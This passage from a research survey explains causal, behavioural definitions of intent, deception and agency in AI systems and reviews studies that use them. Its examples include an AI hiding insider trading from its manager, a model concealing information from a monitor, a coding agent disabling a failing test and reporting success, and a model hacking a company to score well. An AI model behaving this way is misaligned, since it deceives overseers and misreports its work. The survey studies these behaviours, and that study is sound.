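Nobody can directly observe what a neural network believes or values, so Ward and his co-authors also give a behavioural definition of intent. The tester observes the system's policy, guarantees one or more outcomes in the environment, and checks whether the policy changes. If it does, and guaranteeing a smaller set of those outcomes would not have changed it, the system behaviourally intends those outcomes. The tester does not need to know the system's utility function.

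The behavioural and subjective definitions provably agree under two assumptions. The system must respond optimally to every intervention, and it must keep its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. The polarising recommender would then switch to neutral posts once users' opinions were guaranteed, since neutral posts would earn 0.74 and polarising posts 0.66. A system that adapts badly, or for an irrelevant reason, can give a misleading result.

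They first apply the test to experiments that other researchers had run with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In the original training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers placed it in front of the trained agent, the agent ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin did not change the agent's behaviour, which suggests that it had not been running to the end to get the coin. This result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself, because testing every combination of outcomes is infeasible. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, which suggests that it intended to get them.

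They then test GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, by adding a sentence to the prompt that presents an outcome as already settled:

| Situation | Original response | Added information | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| User may be having a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | Call emergency services, do not self-treat | An ambulance is on its way | Chew an aspirin, unless allergic |
| Model has the goal of making the user say "banana" | Hints at a yellow fruit | User mentions a banana | Agrees and stops hinting |
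| Same goal | Hints at a yellow fruit | User mentions an apple | Keeps hinting at a banana |
| User asks for a translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4 | Translates them | User already knows how to make C-4 | Refuses |

The apple is a control, showing that GPT-4 was not simply reacting to the mention of any fruit. In another version, the prompt specified that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user first towards "monkey" and then, once the user had said it, towards "banana", as the definition predicts for a means to an end.

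The C-4 case shows how the test can fail. Taken literally, the result means that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and his co-authors suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text was about until the added sentence named it, much as Louis failed to recognise his uncle. Or the mention of C-4 may have changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. The same doubt applies to any test of this kind on a language model, because the prompt both describes the model's environment and gives it cues about how to behave.

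The evidence is also thin. The demonstrations are single transcripts, and a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A convincing study would run each prompt many times and include many controls like the apple.

### Law and degrees of intention

Lawyers often ask whether a person who caused harm had a guilty state of mind. Hal Ashton proposed a definition of intent for algorithms in 2022 with this question in mind. According to the summary in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025), an agent intends a result if the result is its goal, it could have acted otherwise, and its action foreseeably caused the result.

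Ashton also listed seven requirements for such a definition, and Ward and his co-authors claim that theirs meets all but one. The exception is indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it may not want the passengers to die, but the law can still treat their deaths as intended. The causal definition treats the deaths as an unintended side effect, like the damage to Alice's car. A court that used this definition alone would excuse a system that knowingly did great harm while pursuing a harmless goal.

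Ashton and Franklin also discuss a test from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, who held that people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. This test reverses the causal test by removing the outcome instead of guaranteeing it. Both tests give the same result for the polarising recommender. If opinions had not shifted, polarising posts would have earned 0.36, less than the 0.54 available from neutral posts.

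The two approaches differ on agents that do not plan. A model-free reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each state and has no model with which to predict the results. Ashton and Franklin argue that it can still have intentions if we consider it together with the environment that trained it. A recommender trained for engagement might intend to change users' preferences if that was necessary for the engagement it achieved. The behavioural test could miss this intention, because a recommender with a frozen policy would keep showing polarising posts even if users' opinions were guaranteed regardless of what it showed. The switch to neutral posts would appear only after retraining under the new conditions.

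Another approach measures intention by degree. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) defines an "intention quotient" for how close an agent's policy is to the best policy for reaching a given outcome. It weights these quotients along a sequence of events by a "scope of agency". When the scope of agency is low, the evidence for or against intention is weak.

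The quotient suits systems that act under uncertainty, and it avoids a sharp line between intended and unintended outcomes. But it measures how well behaviour serves an outcome, which can be high even when the outcome was not the reason for the behaviour. If burning down the garage is certain to destroy Alice's car, Bob's policy is as good as any for destroying the car, so he would get a high quotient for an outcome he did not intend.

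### Use in work on accountability

Recent work on accountability has the same aim as the 2024 definition but mostly builds on other measures. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) cites the definition as related work, but his method uses the intention quotient and agency. He proposes using it after an autonomous system has caused harm, to analyse what the system did, partly by generating counterfactual versions of the events.

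*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a score for how far a system behaves like an intentional actor in general. Evaluators rate the system's purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence from 0 to 4, and the average determines which of five levels it belongs to. A hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little oversight scores about 3.0, in the second-highest level. A developer might then require a lawyer's approval for important clauses or limit how much the assistant remembers between drafts. Chiappetta and Mahari have not validated the score, and it serves a different purpose from the causal definition. It could help a developer decide how closely to supervise the assistant, but not whether the assistant inserted a particular clause in order to disadvantage a client.

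*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) bases responsibility on human intent instead. In one example, an operator disabled a GPT model's safety controls and told it only to score well on a security benchmark. The model hacked another company because that was the fastest way to get a high score. In the paper's view, people who set a goal bear more responsibility when a model pursues it in unexpected ways. The paper draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they take to their chosen ends.

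The causal definition distinguishes the operator's intent from the AI model's more sharply. If the operator did not know that hacking was a possible route, it was not in the operator's causal model, so the operator did not intend it, though the AI model may have. Anscombe's principle doesn't attribute that intent to the operator, because the AI model chose the means. Holding the operator responsible therefore requires a different principle, and the paper points to how the law already assigns responsibility when a child or a domesticated animal causes harm.

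## When does an AI system deceive?

On a common philosophical definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, 2023) gives mathematical definitions of this idea that refer only to how agents behave. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definitions and uses them to train agents that do not deceive.

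### Several agents in one diagram

A structural causal influence model has one agent. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, extended it to structural causal games, which have several agents and assign each decision and each utility to one of them. Koller and Milch's older multi-agent diagrams supported only predictions, whereas a structural causal game also supports interventions and counterfactuals, because it becomes an ordinary structural causal model once every agent has a policy.

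An agent's best policy now depends on what the others do, so researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. A game may have several equilibria, and a causal question can have a different answer in each. Hammond and colleagues allow for this by asking, for example, whether an intervention would raise an agent's expected utility in every equilibrium.

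### The war game

The standard example has two players, a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends its position or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

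Suppose the target attacks only when the signaller retreats. The payoffs are then as follows:

| Signaller's type | Action | Target's response | Signaller gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defend | No attack | 3 | 1 |
| Strong | Retreat | Attack | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | Defend | No attack | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | Retreat | Attack | 1 | 1 |

A weak signaller does better by defending, so the signaller's best policy is always to defend. This policy earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average, compared with 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 for the honest policy of defending only when strong. The target can't improve on its own policy either, because nine out of ten signallers who defend are strong, so leaving them alone earns 0.9 on average and attacking them earns 0.1. The two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium. If fewer than half of all signallers were strong, the bluff would fail, because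 the target would do better to attack anyone who always defended.

The game has no variable for what the target thinks, so the definition infers belief from behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it meets two conditions:

- It acts as it would if it had observed that the proposition was true.
- It would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

When a weak signaller defends, the target holds off, just as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. If it had seen that the signaller was weak, it would have attacked. So the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

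The signaller deceives the target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The signaller does not believe the proposition.

Comparing the bluff with the honest policy tests the first condition. If the target were certain not to attack, the honest policy would earn 3 for either type, more than the 2.9 from bluffing. The signaller would then have no reason to bluff, so it intends to prevent the attack. Guaranteeing no attack makes a difference only when the signaller is weak, which is also the only time the target's belief is false. The signaller therefore deceives the target in one game out of ten.

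### What each condition excludes

Unlike an earlier definition, the first condition excludes accidental misleading. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) avoided mentioning belief or intent. Roughly, they held that an agent has an incentive to deceive if its best policy influences another agent's decision, this influence would vanish if the other agent could observe the truth, and the other agent would then decide differently.

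In one example, an AI system guards a diamond and is rewarded for accurately predicting its location. The system can either give coordinates too precise for a person to understand or state whether the diamond is in the vault. The coordinates earn more reward because they are more accurate, so the system gives those, and the human operator has to guess whether the diamond is in the vault. The system has an incentive to deceive under the 2022 definition but not under the 2023 definition, because the operator's decisions do not affect the system's reward.

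The second condition excludes failed attempts and influence through true beliefs. For example, a strong signaller also defends to prevent an attack, but the target ends up with a correct belief.

The third condition is meant to exclude honest error. Suppose the signaller learns its strength from a scout, and defends if the scout reports strength but retreats if it reports weakness. If the scout is wrong, a weak signaller may defend and mislead the target. But the signaller acts as though it were strong, and would have retreated if it had observed weakness. It therefore believes it is strong, and does not deceive the target.

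However, the third condition is easier to meet than it looks, because an agent can lack a belief without believing the opposite. In another example from 2022, an AI system can deliver or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. The report predicts whether another country is about to launch a nuclear attack, and a human who reads it will retaliate against a predicted attack. The system is rewarded for preventing any launch. If an attack is unlikely, the human will not launch without the report, so the system withholds it.

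In this case, all three conditions hold when the report predicts an attack. The human acts as though no attack were coming, the system withheld the report to get that result, and the system lacks the belief that no attack is coming. Ward and colleagues had expected in 2022 that a definition based on honesty would exclude this case, because the system does not know what it is hiding.

A stricter third condition, requiring the deceiver to believe that the proposition is false, would exclude the unread report, but it would also exclude the signaller in the war game. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its strength. The test can't detect knowledge that doesn't affect what an agent does, and a successful bluffer often has to act as if it lacked such knowledge.

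### What a graph can rule out

The graphical criterion for intention also applies here. A signaller can deceive a target only if there is a directed path from the signaller's decision through the target's decision to the signaller's utility. The diamond example has no such path because the system's reward depends only on its own prediction.

The definition of belief gives a second test. A target that observes every variable in a proposition can't have a false belief about it. If the proposition is false, the target has observed this and acts accordingly. To believe the proposition, it would have to act as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and the definition requires those two actions to differ. Ward and colleagues had proved a similar result for their 2022 definition: no agent has an incentive to signal a variable to someone who already observes it.

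Like the criteria for incentives, these tests can rule out deception but can't establish it. For example, the graph of the war game allows deception, but the optimal policy would be honest if avoiding an attack were worth only 0.5 to the signaller, because a weak signaller would then get 0.5 by defending and 1 by retreating.

The first test rules out few systems trained on human approval. If a person reads an answer and then rates it, and the rating determines the reward, a path runs from the answer through the person's decision to the reward. The second test rules out deception about anything the person can check directly, but this is of little help because people most want to rely on the system for things they can't check.

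### Training an agent not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues compared two remedies in small games, using a minimal form of reinforcement learning. The signaller learned by playing in randomly chosen settings, while the target's policy stayed fixed.

The first remedy is a path-specific objective, which here removes the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's decision. In the war game, the signaller's only remaining utility comes from taking the action that suits its type, and it learns to be honest.

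The second remedy is shielding, in which a check blocks unsafe policies:

1. The designer supplies a reference policy that is known to be safe.
2. Training proposes a policy that earns more.
3. The check goes through every possible setting and tests whether the new policy deceives the target about a chosen proposition, compared with the reference policy.
4. If the new policy does not deceive, it becomes the new reference policy. Otherwise the shield rejects it.

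The second game shows why removing influence altogether can go too far. The signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2), and the target bets on what it is after hearing the signaller's report. The signaller usually gains when the target bets correctly, but in one game out of ten it gains more if the target bets on the next number up (or on 0, if the number is 2). An unrestricted signaller tells the truth in most games and lies in the rest, and the target still does best to follow the report.

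Sahbane and colleagues report which kind of policy each method learned. In the following table, the rewards for the war game come from the payoffs above. The rewards for the betting game are based on the assumption that a correct bet is worth 1 to the signaller and a successful lie is worth 2.

| Method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Deceptive, 2.9 | Deceptive, 1.1 |
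| Path-specific objective | Honest, 2.8 | Learns nothing, 0.4 |
| Shielding | Honest, 2.8 | Honest, 1.0 |

In the war game, an honest signaller earns 0.1 less reward, a loss of about 3%, whichever method makes it honest. In the betting game, the signaller can earn a reward only by influencing the target. The path-specific objective stops it from learning to do this, so the target has to guess and is right a third of the time. The objective therefore prevents useful advice as well as lies, and it would also prevent an AI system from learning to teach or persuade people.

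Shielding preserves honest influence, but the designer needs much more information: a complete causal model, a safe policy to start from, and a list of the propositions to check. The list is necessary because a shield that checks only for lies about the number will miss lies about anything else. The games have only one step, and their optimal policies are simple enough to work out by hand.

Sahbane and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of settings when a problem is too large to check them all. Sampling would lose the guarantee. In the war game, a sample of ten settings would contain no weak signaller about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$), and the bluff would then pass the check.

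### Do language models have stable enough beliefs?

In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager under pressure to perform. It received an illegal insider tip, sometimes traded on it, and sometimes hid this from its manager. This looks like deception by the 2023 definition, but only if the model has beliefs and goals that researchers can identify.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that researchers can usually do this. An observer can guess what an animal wants and infer what it believes from its actions, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. In a conversation, the model also does little besides make statements, so researchers have few other actions to compare those statements with.

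Experiments show that a prompt can change what a model appears to believe. When a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, ordinary questioning rarely got it to say otherwise. Gemini behaved differently with MASK, a collection of prompts that pressure models to lie, often while playing a character. Most of the models tested judged these scenarios much less plausible than real users' prompts, and when told to stop role-playing, the models almost always dropped their characters. A false statement can therefore reflect either a changed belief or a performance.

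The definition can handle some of this, because it applies to one game at a time. If Gemini consistently acts as Qwen under a given prompt, then in that context it believes it is Qwen, and its answer is not deceptive. Smith and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Role-play also becomes clearer once the researcher specifies the target. If the manager is a fictional character and the real user knows it, no real person has a false belief. Smith and colleagues treat beliefs as states that help predict behaviour, which is close to the behavioural definition. They recommend changing a scenario in controlled ways to see how the model responds.

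The practical problem from the C-4 test for intention remains. The added sentence may have changed more than the researchers meant it to. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that use tools. If a coding agent disables a failing test and then reports that every test passed, a researcher can compare its report with what it did.

### Should the definition mention intent?

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a large survey of the field, avoid the question of intention. They classify a signal as deceptive under three conditions:

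- The receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential benefit.
- The action is a reasonable response to what the receiver believes.
- That belief differs from what the signaller believes.

One argument for defining deception by a signal's effects rather than by intent is that researchers can measure those effects, but nobody knows whether a model's written reasoning reveals its real intentions. A broad definition is also useful for safety. Ward and colleagues argued in 2022 that in critical applications, a guarantee against all misleading behaviour is worth more than one against intentional deception alone.

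Like the definition of deception in the survey *AI Deception*, the causal definition of intention does not refer to hidden mental states, and researchers can test it through behaviour. The survey also needs a criterion that serves the same purpose as intention. For example, a language model that invents a reference may get a good rating for it, which meets the survey's three conditions if the model has some sense that the reference is not real. *AI Deception* excludes such lucky errors by requiring a strategic pattern, in which the signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the signaller, recurs in similar situations, and demonstrably affects the receiver. The first of these requirements is close to a test of whether the benefit explains the behaviour.

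The survey's definition also requires attributing beliefs to the system, since its third condition compares the receiver's belief with the signaller's. The two definitions differ when someone tells what they think is a lie but turns out to be right. The listener's belief is then true but differs from the speaker's, so this is deception under the survey's definition but not under the 2023 causal definition.

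### Does the behaviour show the mechanism?

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) begins with a machine that tosses two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. Anyone judging by the output alone would then call the machine deceitful, although nothing in it selects a lie because of the lie's effect.

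Shkolnikov describes four mistakes that researchers can make with language models:

- They may take a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. If a model "secretly" picks a number and gives its answer several turns later, it may not have settled on any number until then.
- They may take a random output as a preference. Models usually pick each word partly by chance, so a model that strongly favours admitting a trade will occasionally deny it.
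- They may take any preference for a falsehood as a wish to mislead. A useful check is whether the model also falsely confesses to trades it never made. Only the false denial protects its gains.
- They may assume that the model developed a deceptive strategy by itself when the prompt or the training data supplied it.

In Shkolnikov's experiments with two families of openly available models, some behaviour looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism it suggested. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly a model favoured a misleading answer. The results come from a single researcher's preprint and need replication.

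The causal definition already gives the right answer for the coins. They would fall the same way even if the machine were guaranteed to keep its gains, so by the behavioural test the machine intends nothing. The same test addresses false preferences, because it checks whether the advantage of misleading someone explains the behaviour. Random outputs are harder to classify, because the expected-utility version of the definition assumes that the agent follows its policy for the sake of the reward, and so could count a slip that benefits the agent as intended. The behavioural version would count it as intended only if the model made fewer such slips once its gains were guaranteed.

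Where a strategy came from matters less for defining deception than for deciding who is responsible and how to prevent a repetition. A salesperson who follows a dishonest script can still intend to mislead the customer. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit also allows the objective to come from outside the system.

A learned habit is the most difficult case. Smith and colleagues compare it to a dog that has learned to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, whether or not it has any idea what its owner thinks. They also ask whether a learned habit explains the loan experiment with MONA, in which an ordinarily trained model hid applicants' nationality in the wording of its summaries. They expect that training gave the model a habit of describing some applicants more critically, without any plan to deceive. The behavioural test would find no intent in such a model, just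 as it finds none in the recommender whose policy is frozen, even though the model has the habit because it misled a monitor during training.

### Use in research on deception

Smith and colleagues cite the 2023 paper for the idea of strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe it in words rather than with structural causal games. Other studies show a need for something more exact, whether or not they use this definition.

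Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise research on scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals that their developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Excitement about their work faded after Herb Terrace systematically recorded his own chimpanzee's signs and found that trainers had been unknowingly prompting them.

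Summerfield and colleagues argue that many studies of scheming also rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions and describe models in terms of beliefs and desires that the evidence does not support. They argue that the field has a definition of scheming but no clear theory of what would count as evidence for it.

In one of their examples, a model wrote positive comments about an electric vehicle company at the company's request. When asked in a later audit to report any unethical requests, it did not mention this one. The original study called the omission spontaneous deception, but the model may not have considered the request unethical. This possibility matters for the third condition of the causal definition. A researcher could test it by asking the model to judge the same request when nothing depends on its answer, though the changed context might also change its judgement.

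In another example, models were told to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and did so. One would also expect this result from models that follow instructions. Testing the first condition would require a further comparison, to see whether a model still gives wrong answers when the outcome it is supposed to protect is already guaranteed.

### Can training guarantee honesty?

In June 2026, Ward and Everitt returned to the subject with three co-authors in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The paper concerns how developers can train a system to report what it believes when it knows things they can't check, a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021.

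The paper calls a variable latent for the developers if they can't observe it. Their training objective can then depend on it only indirectly. For example, a system might answer questions about the weather using temperature, rainfall and wind measurements. If nobody recorded whether the sun was shining, the developers can't directly reward correct answers about sunshine.

The paper uses two causal influence diagrams, one for the real environment and one for the system's own model of it. An answer is truthful if it matches the real value, and honest if it gives the value most probable according to the system's own model. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can therefore be honest without being truthful.

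Rewarding a system for truth also rewards it for honesty if the system is capable enough and has enough information. The paper calls a system robustly capable if it finds an optimal policy however conditions in its environment change. For instance, if such a system learns that a weather station's wind gauge has jammed, it stops relying on the gauge. Jonathan Richens and Everitt had shown earlier that a system with this ability must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. If its observations also determine the answer to a question, its best guess will be correct, so it will be rewarded for reporting that guess honestly.

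This result applies to almost all environments with a single decision and a single utility, if the answer does not influence the outcome. It therefore does not cover, for example, a system whose forecast of bankruptcy causes the bankruptcy.

Developers reward the answers that an evaluator judges to be true, but the evaluator can be wrong. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system learns to reproduce them and so becomes dishonest. Random mistakes may do less harm because the system can't learn to predict them.

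The main theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes at all during training. It has three further assumptions:

- The reward depends on whether an answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator would make mistakes under some conditions that do not occur in training.
- The training method is indifferent between all systems that are robustly capable under the training conditions.

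Under these assumptions, training may produce an "evaluation simulator", a system that gives the answer the evaluator would accept instead of the one it believes. The paper's example is a system trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using examples that human engineers have labeled without error. On these examples, an honest system that reports whether the code works gives the same answers, and gets the same reward, as a simulator that predicts the engineers' labels. They differ only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineers to notice, in which case the honest system reports the fault and the simulator calls the code correct.

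Both goals lead to the same optimal behaviour in training, so a method based only on that behaviour cannot distinguish them. More examples from the same conditions would not help, because a system with either goal would label those correctly too.

The paper's title is a stronger claim than its theorem supports. The theorem shows that such training cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not show that an honest system is impossible or how likely one is. Real training methods may favor some capable systems over others because some solutions may be easier for a network to learn, though nothing ensures that the easier ones are honest. The theorem also does not cover methods that examine a network's internal workings, which the paper suggests using to provide feedback.

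The paper simplifies the problem by considering only questions about the value of a variable and by assuming that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. A very capable system might use concepts that have no equivalent in its developers' questions, which would make it unclear what counts as an honest answer.

An evaluation simulator is also not necessarily a deceiver by the 2023 definition. It has learned the goal of giving answers that people would accept, and it may pursue that goal without aiming to influence anyone's later decisions. A test for deception that requires such an aim could therefore fail to flag a system that regularly says things it does not believe.

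## How can an experiment show that a system contains an agent?

All the analyses so far start from a diagram in which someone has already marked the decisions and utilities. If the wrong nodes are marked, the results can be wrong, because the criteria for an instrumental control incentive (ICI), intention and deception all depend on whether there is a path from a decision to a utility. For example, the analysis can rule out an incentive that the system has.

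*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) proposed deriving the labels from experiments. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

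Definitions that consider only a system's actual behaviour can wrongly count the rock as an agent. For example, Laurent Orseau and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a system is an agent if assuming it has a goal shortens the description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that the rock could pass this test by accident, while a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice could fail it because the description of its behaviour is already too short to compress.

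### Mechanism variables

In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes. To represent changes in these functions, researchers add a mechanism variable for each original, or object-level, variable. The mechanism variable for X, written $\tilde{X}$, represents how X depends on its causes. If D is a decision, $\tilde{D}$ is the agent's rule for making it.

A mechanised causal graph contains both object-level variables and mechanism variables. Each mechanism variable has an arrow to its own object-level variable and may also have arrows to other mechanism variables. Hammond and colleagues developed these graphs for games in which the decisions and utilities are known. Kenton and colleagues removed the decision and utility labels so that an experimenter could try to recover them.

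Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. The physical law that relates altitude to temperature, for instance, is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Agents break this assumption. A firm, for example, changes its pricing rule when its customers' buying habits change. An arrow between two mechanism variables is therefore a sign that an agent may be present.

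Such an arrow can arise through learning. Suppose an algorithm repeatedly chooses between slot machines. The payout rule affects what the algorithm wins in one round, and the algorithm uses that result to adjust its policy for the next. If we leave the separate rounds out of the graph, this influence appears as an arrow from the payout rule to the policy.

In practice, an intervention on a mechanism applies in every round, so the system can learn about it and adapt. An intervention on an object-level variable applies in one round after learning has finished, so the system cannot adapt to it.

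### The mouse and the cheese

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), but the ground is icy, so it reaches the chosen square with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The object-level arrows are D → X → U.

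An experimenter who doesn't know which variable is the decision, or what the mouse wants, proceeds as follows:

1. **Find the arrows.** For every pair of variables, including mechanism variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed and changes one of the pair. If the distribution of the other one changes under any of the fixed settings, there is an arrow between them. This is leave-one-out causal discovery.
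2. **Label the arrows between mechanisms.** An arrow from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{V}$ is "terminal" if it passes two tests. $\tilde{V}$ must still respond to $\tilde{W}$ when W no longer affects anything downstream, and it must stop responding when V no longer affects anything downstream.
3. **Identify decisions and utilities.** If the arrow from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{V}$ is terminal, V is a decision and W is a utility.
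4. **Group them into agents.** Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. Removing the mechanism variables leaves an ordinary influence diagram, with one or more agents.

In the mouse example, the experimenter first changes the ice and the location of the cheese, giving the mouse enough trials to learn about each change. The chances of getting the cheese follow from the numbers above.

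| Chance of reaching the chosen square | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |

Moving the cheese changes how the mouse's position determines its utility, so it is an intervention on $\tilde{U}$. The mouse responds by switching from right to left, which gives an arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$. The mouse also switches when the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, which gives an arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$.

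To test whether the mouse values position for its own sake, the experimenter then gives it cheese at random, wherever it ends up. The mouse no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, so the arrow from $\tilde{X}$ is not terminal, and position is only a means to the cheese.

The arrow from $\tilde{U}$ passes both tests. U doesn't affect any other variable, so removing its effects changes nothing, and the mouse still responds to the location of the cheese. But if the experimenter carries the mouse to a square regardless of its choice, the location no longer affects what the mouse should choose, and the mouse stops responding to it. The procedure therefore labels D as a decision and U as its utility.

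### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- The experimenter can install any deterministic rule for how a variable depends on its direct causes.
- Agents learn about every such change and respond with the policy that is best for them in every situation.
- An agent with several equally good policies always ranks them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
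- Only decisions have mechanisms that respond to others for the sake of their downstream effects.
- Each agent's decisions can affect its own utilities, and no chain of such effects connects one agent's decisions and utilities to another's.

The theorem assumes that the system consists of optimising agents and ordinary mechanisms. It shows that the procedure will find the agents in such a system, but not that everything the procedure labels as an agent is one. Without all of the theorem's assumptions, the procedure can still find a decision if the agent adapts to the available interventions, but it may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

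The conversion also works in the other direction, so an engineer can use a proposed diagram to predict experimental results. To check whether the mechanism of a variable V matters to a decision D, the engineer adds an imaginary new cause of V to the diagram. If an open path connects this new cause to a utility downstream of D, given D and its observations, there should be an arrow from $\tilde{V}$ to $\tilde{D}$. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses the same kind of test, in which the arrow exists exactly when the best rule for D depends on how V is determined. If experiments produce a different set of arrows, at least one assumption or part of the proposed diagram is wrong.

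The last of the five assumptions is the most restrictive. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a human and a robot share one reward. The procedure connects all their decisions to the same utility and identifies them as a single agent.

The procedure can also miss an agent altogether. Suppose Anna can reward or punish Ben, but only Ben's actions affect the outcome Anna cares about. Her choice has no direct path to her utility, so the procedure labels both her choice and her utility as chance variables. But Anna can still pursue her goal through threats or bargains. For example, a policy of punishing Ben when he disappoints her could change what he does.

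### An incentive missing from the diagram

Kenton and colleagues found a problem in the earlier proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. This change removes the ICI on opinion, according to the usual diagram.

However, developers often train such click predictors on data from past users. If users' opinions began to respond differently to posts, the data would change, and so would the predictor and the recommender's policy. In the mechanised graph, this dependence is a path from the mechanism for opinion, through the mechanism for the reward, to the recommender's decision rule. The recommender adapts to how its posts influence people, so by this definition it influences them in a goal-directed way.

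A predictor built by some other method might not depend on how opinions change. The ordinary influence diagram would be the same for both systems, although only one of them adapts to its influence on users. Kenton and colleagues say this "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis", including the analysis in several papers by members of their own team. They conclude that the analysis can be trusted only when no mechanism except a decision rule responds to other mechanisms.

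The proof that the ICI criterion is sound still holds, because it applies to a model whose functions stay fixed while the agent optimises. Retraining the click predictor changes the function that computes the reward. Carey and colleagues warned in 2020 that a predictor might absorb the effects of changing opinions, and the mechanised graph shows where this would happen.

### The actor and the critic

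The actor-critic system from the first section raises a similar problem. In its simplest version, the actor chooses one action A, which affects the state of the world S, which in turn determines the reward R. The critic gives a score Q to each possible action. The actor's utility Y is the score of the action it chooses, and the critic's utility is higher when that score is closer to the real reward:

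$W = −(R − Y)^2$

In 2019, Paul Christiano pointed out to the researchers that one could reasonably draw this system with the critic as the only agent. In that diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on a directed path from the critic's decision to its utility. The criterion therefore rules out an ICI on either, although the system as a whole clearly acts on the state to get reward.

The discovery procedure finds two agents instead. Suppose we change how actions affect the state but hold the critic's scores fixed. The actor makes the same choice, because it only follows the scores. If the critic can adapt, it changes its scores, and the actor then changes its action. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's rule and another from the critic's rule to the actor's rule, but none directly from the state's mechanism to the actor's rule.

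This corrects the diagram but does not settle what the system has an incentive to do, because the ICI criterion applies only to diagrams with a single agent. Kenton and colleagues also drew a simpler diagram with one agent and the path action → state → reward, where the criterion allows an ICI on the state. They considered this diagram accurate too, but did not prove that the simplification was legitimate.

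### Treating several parts as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) supplied the missing argument in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model can stand in for a detailed one. The modeller matches each variable in the simple model with one or more variables in the detailed model, and specifies how to translate the variables' values and the interventions on their mechanisms.

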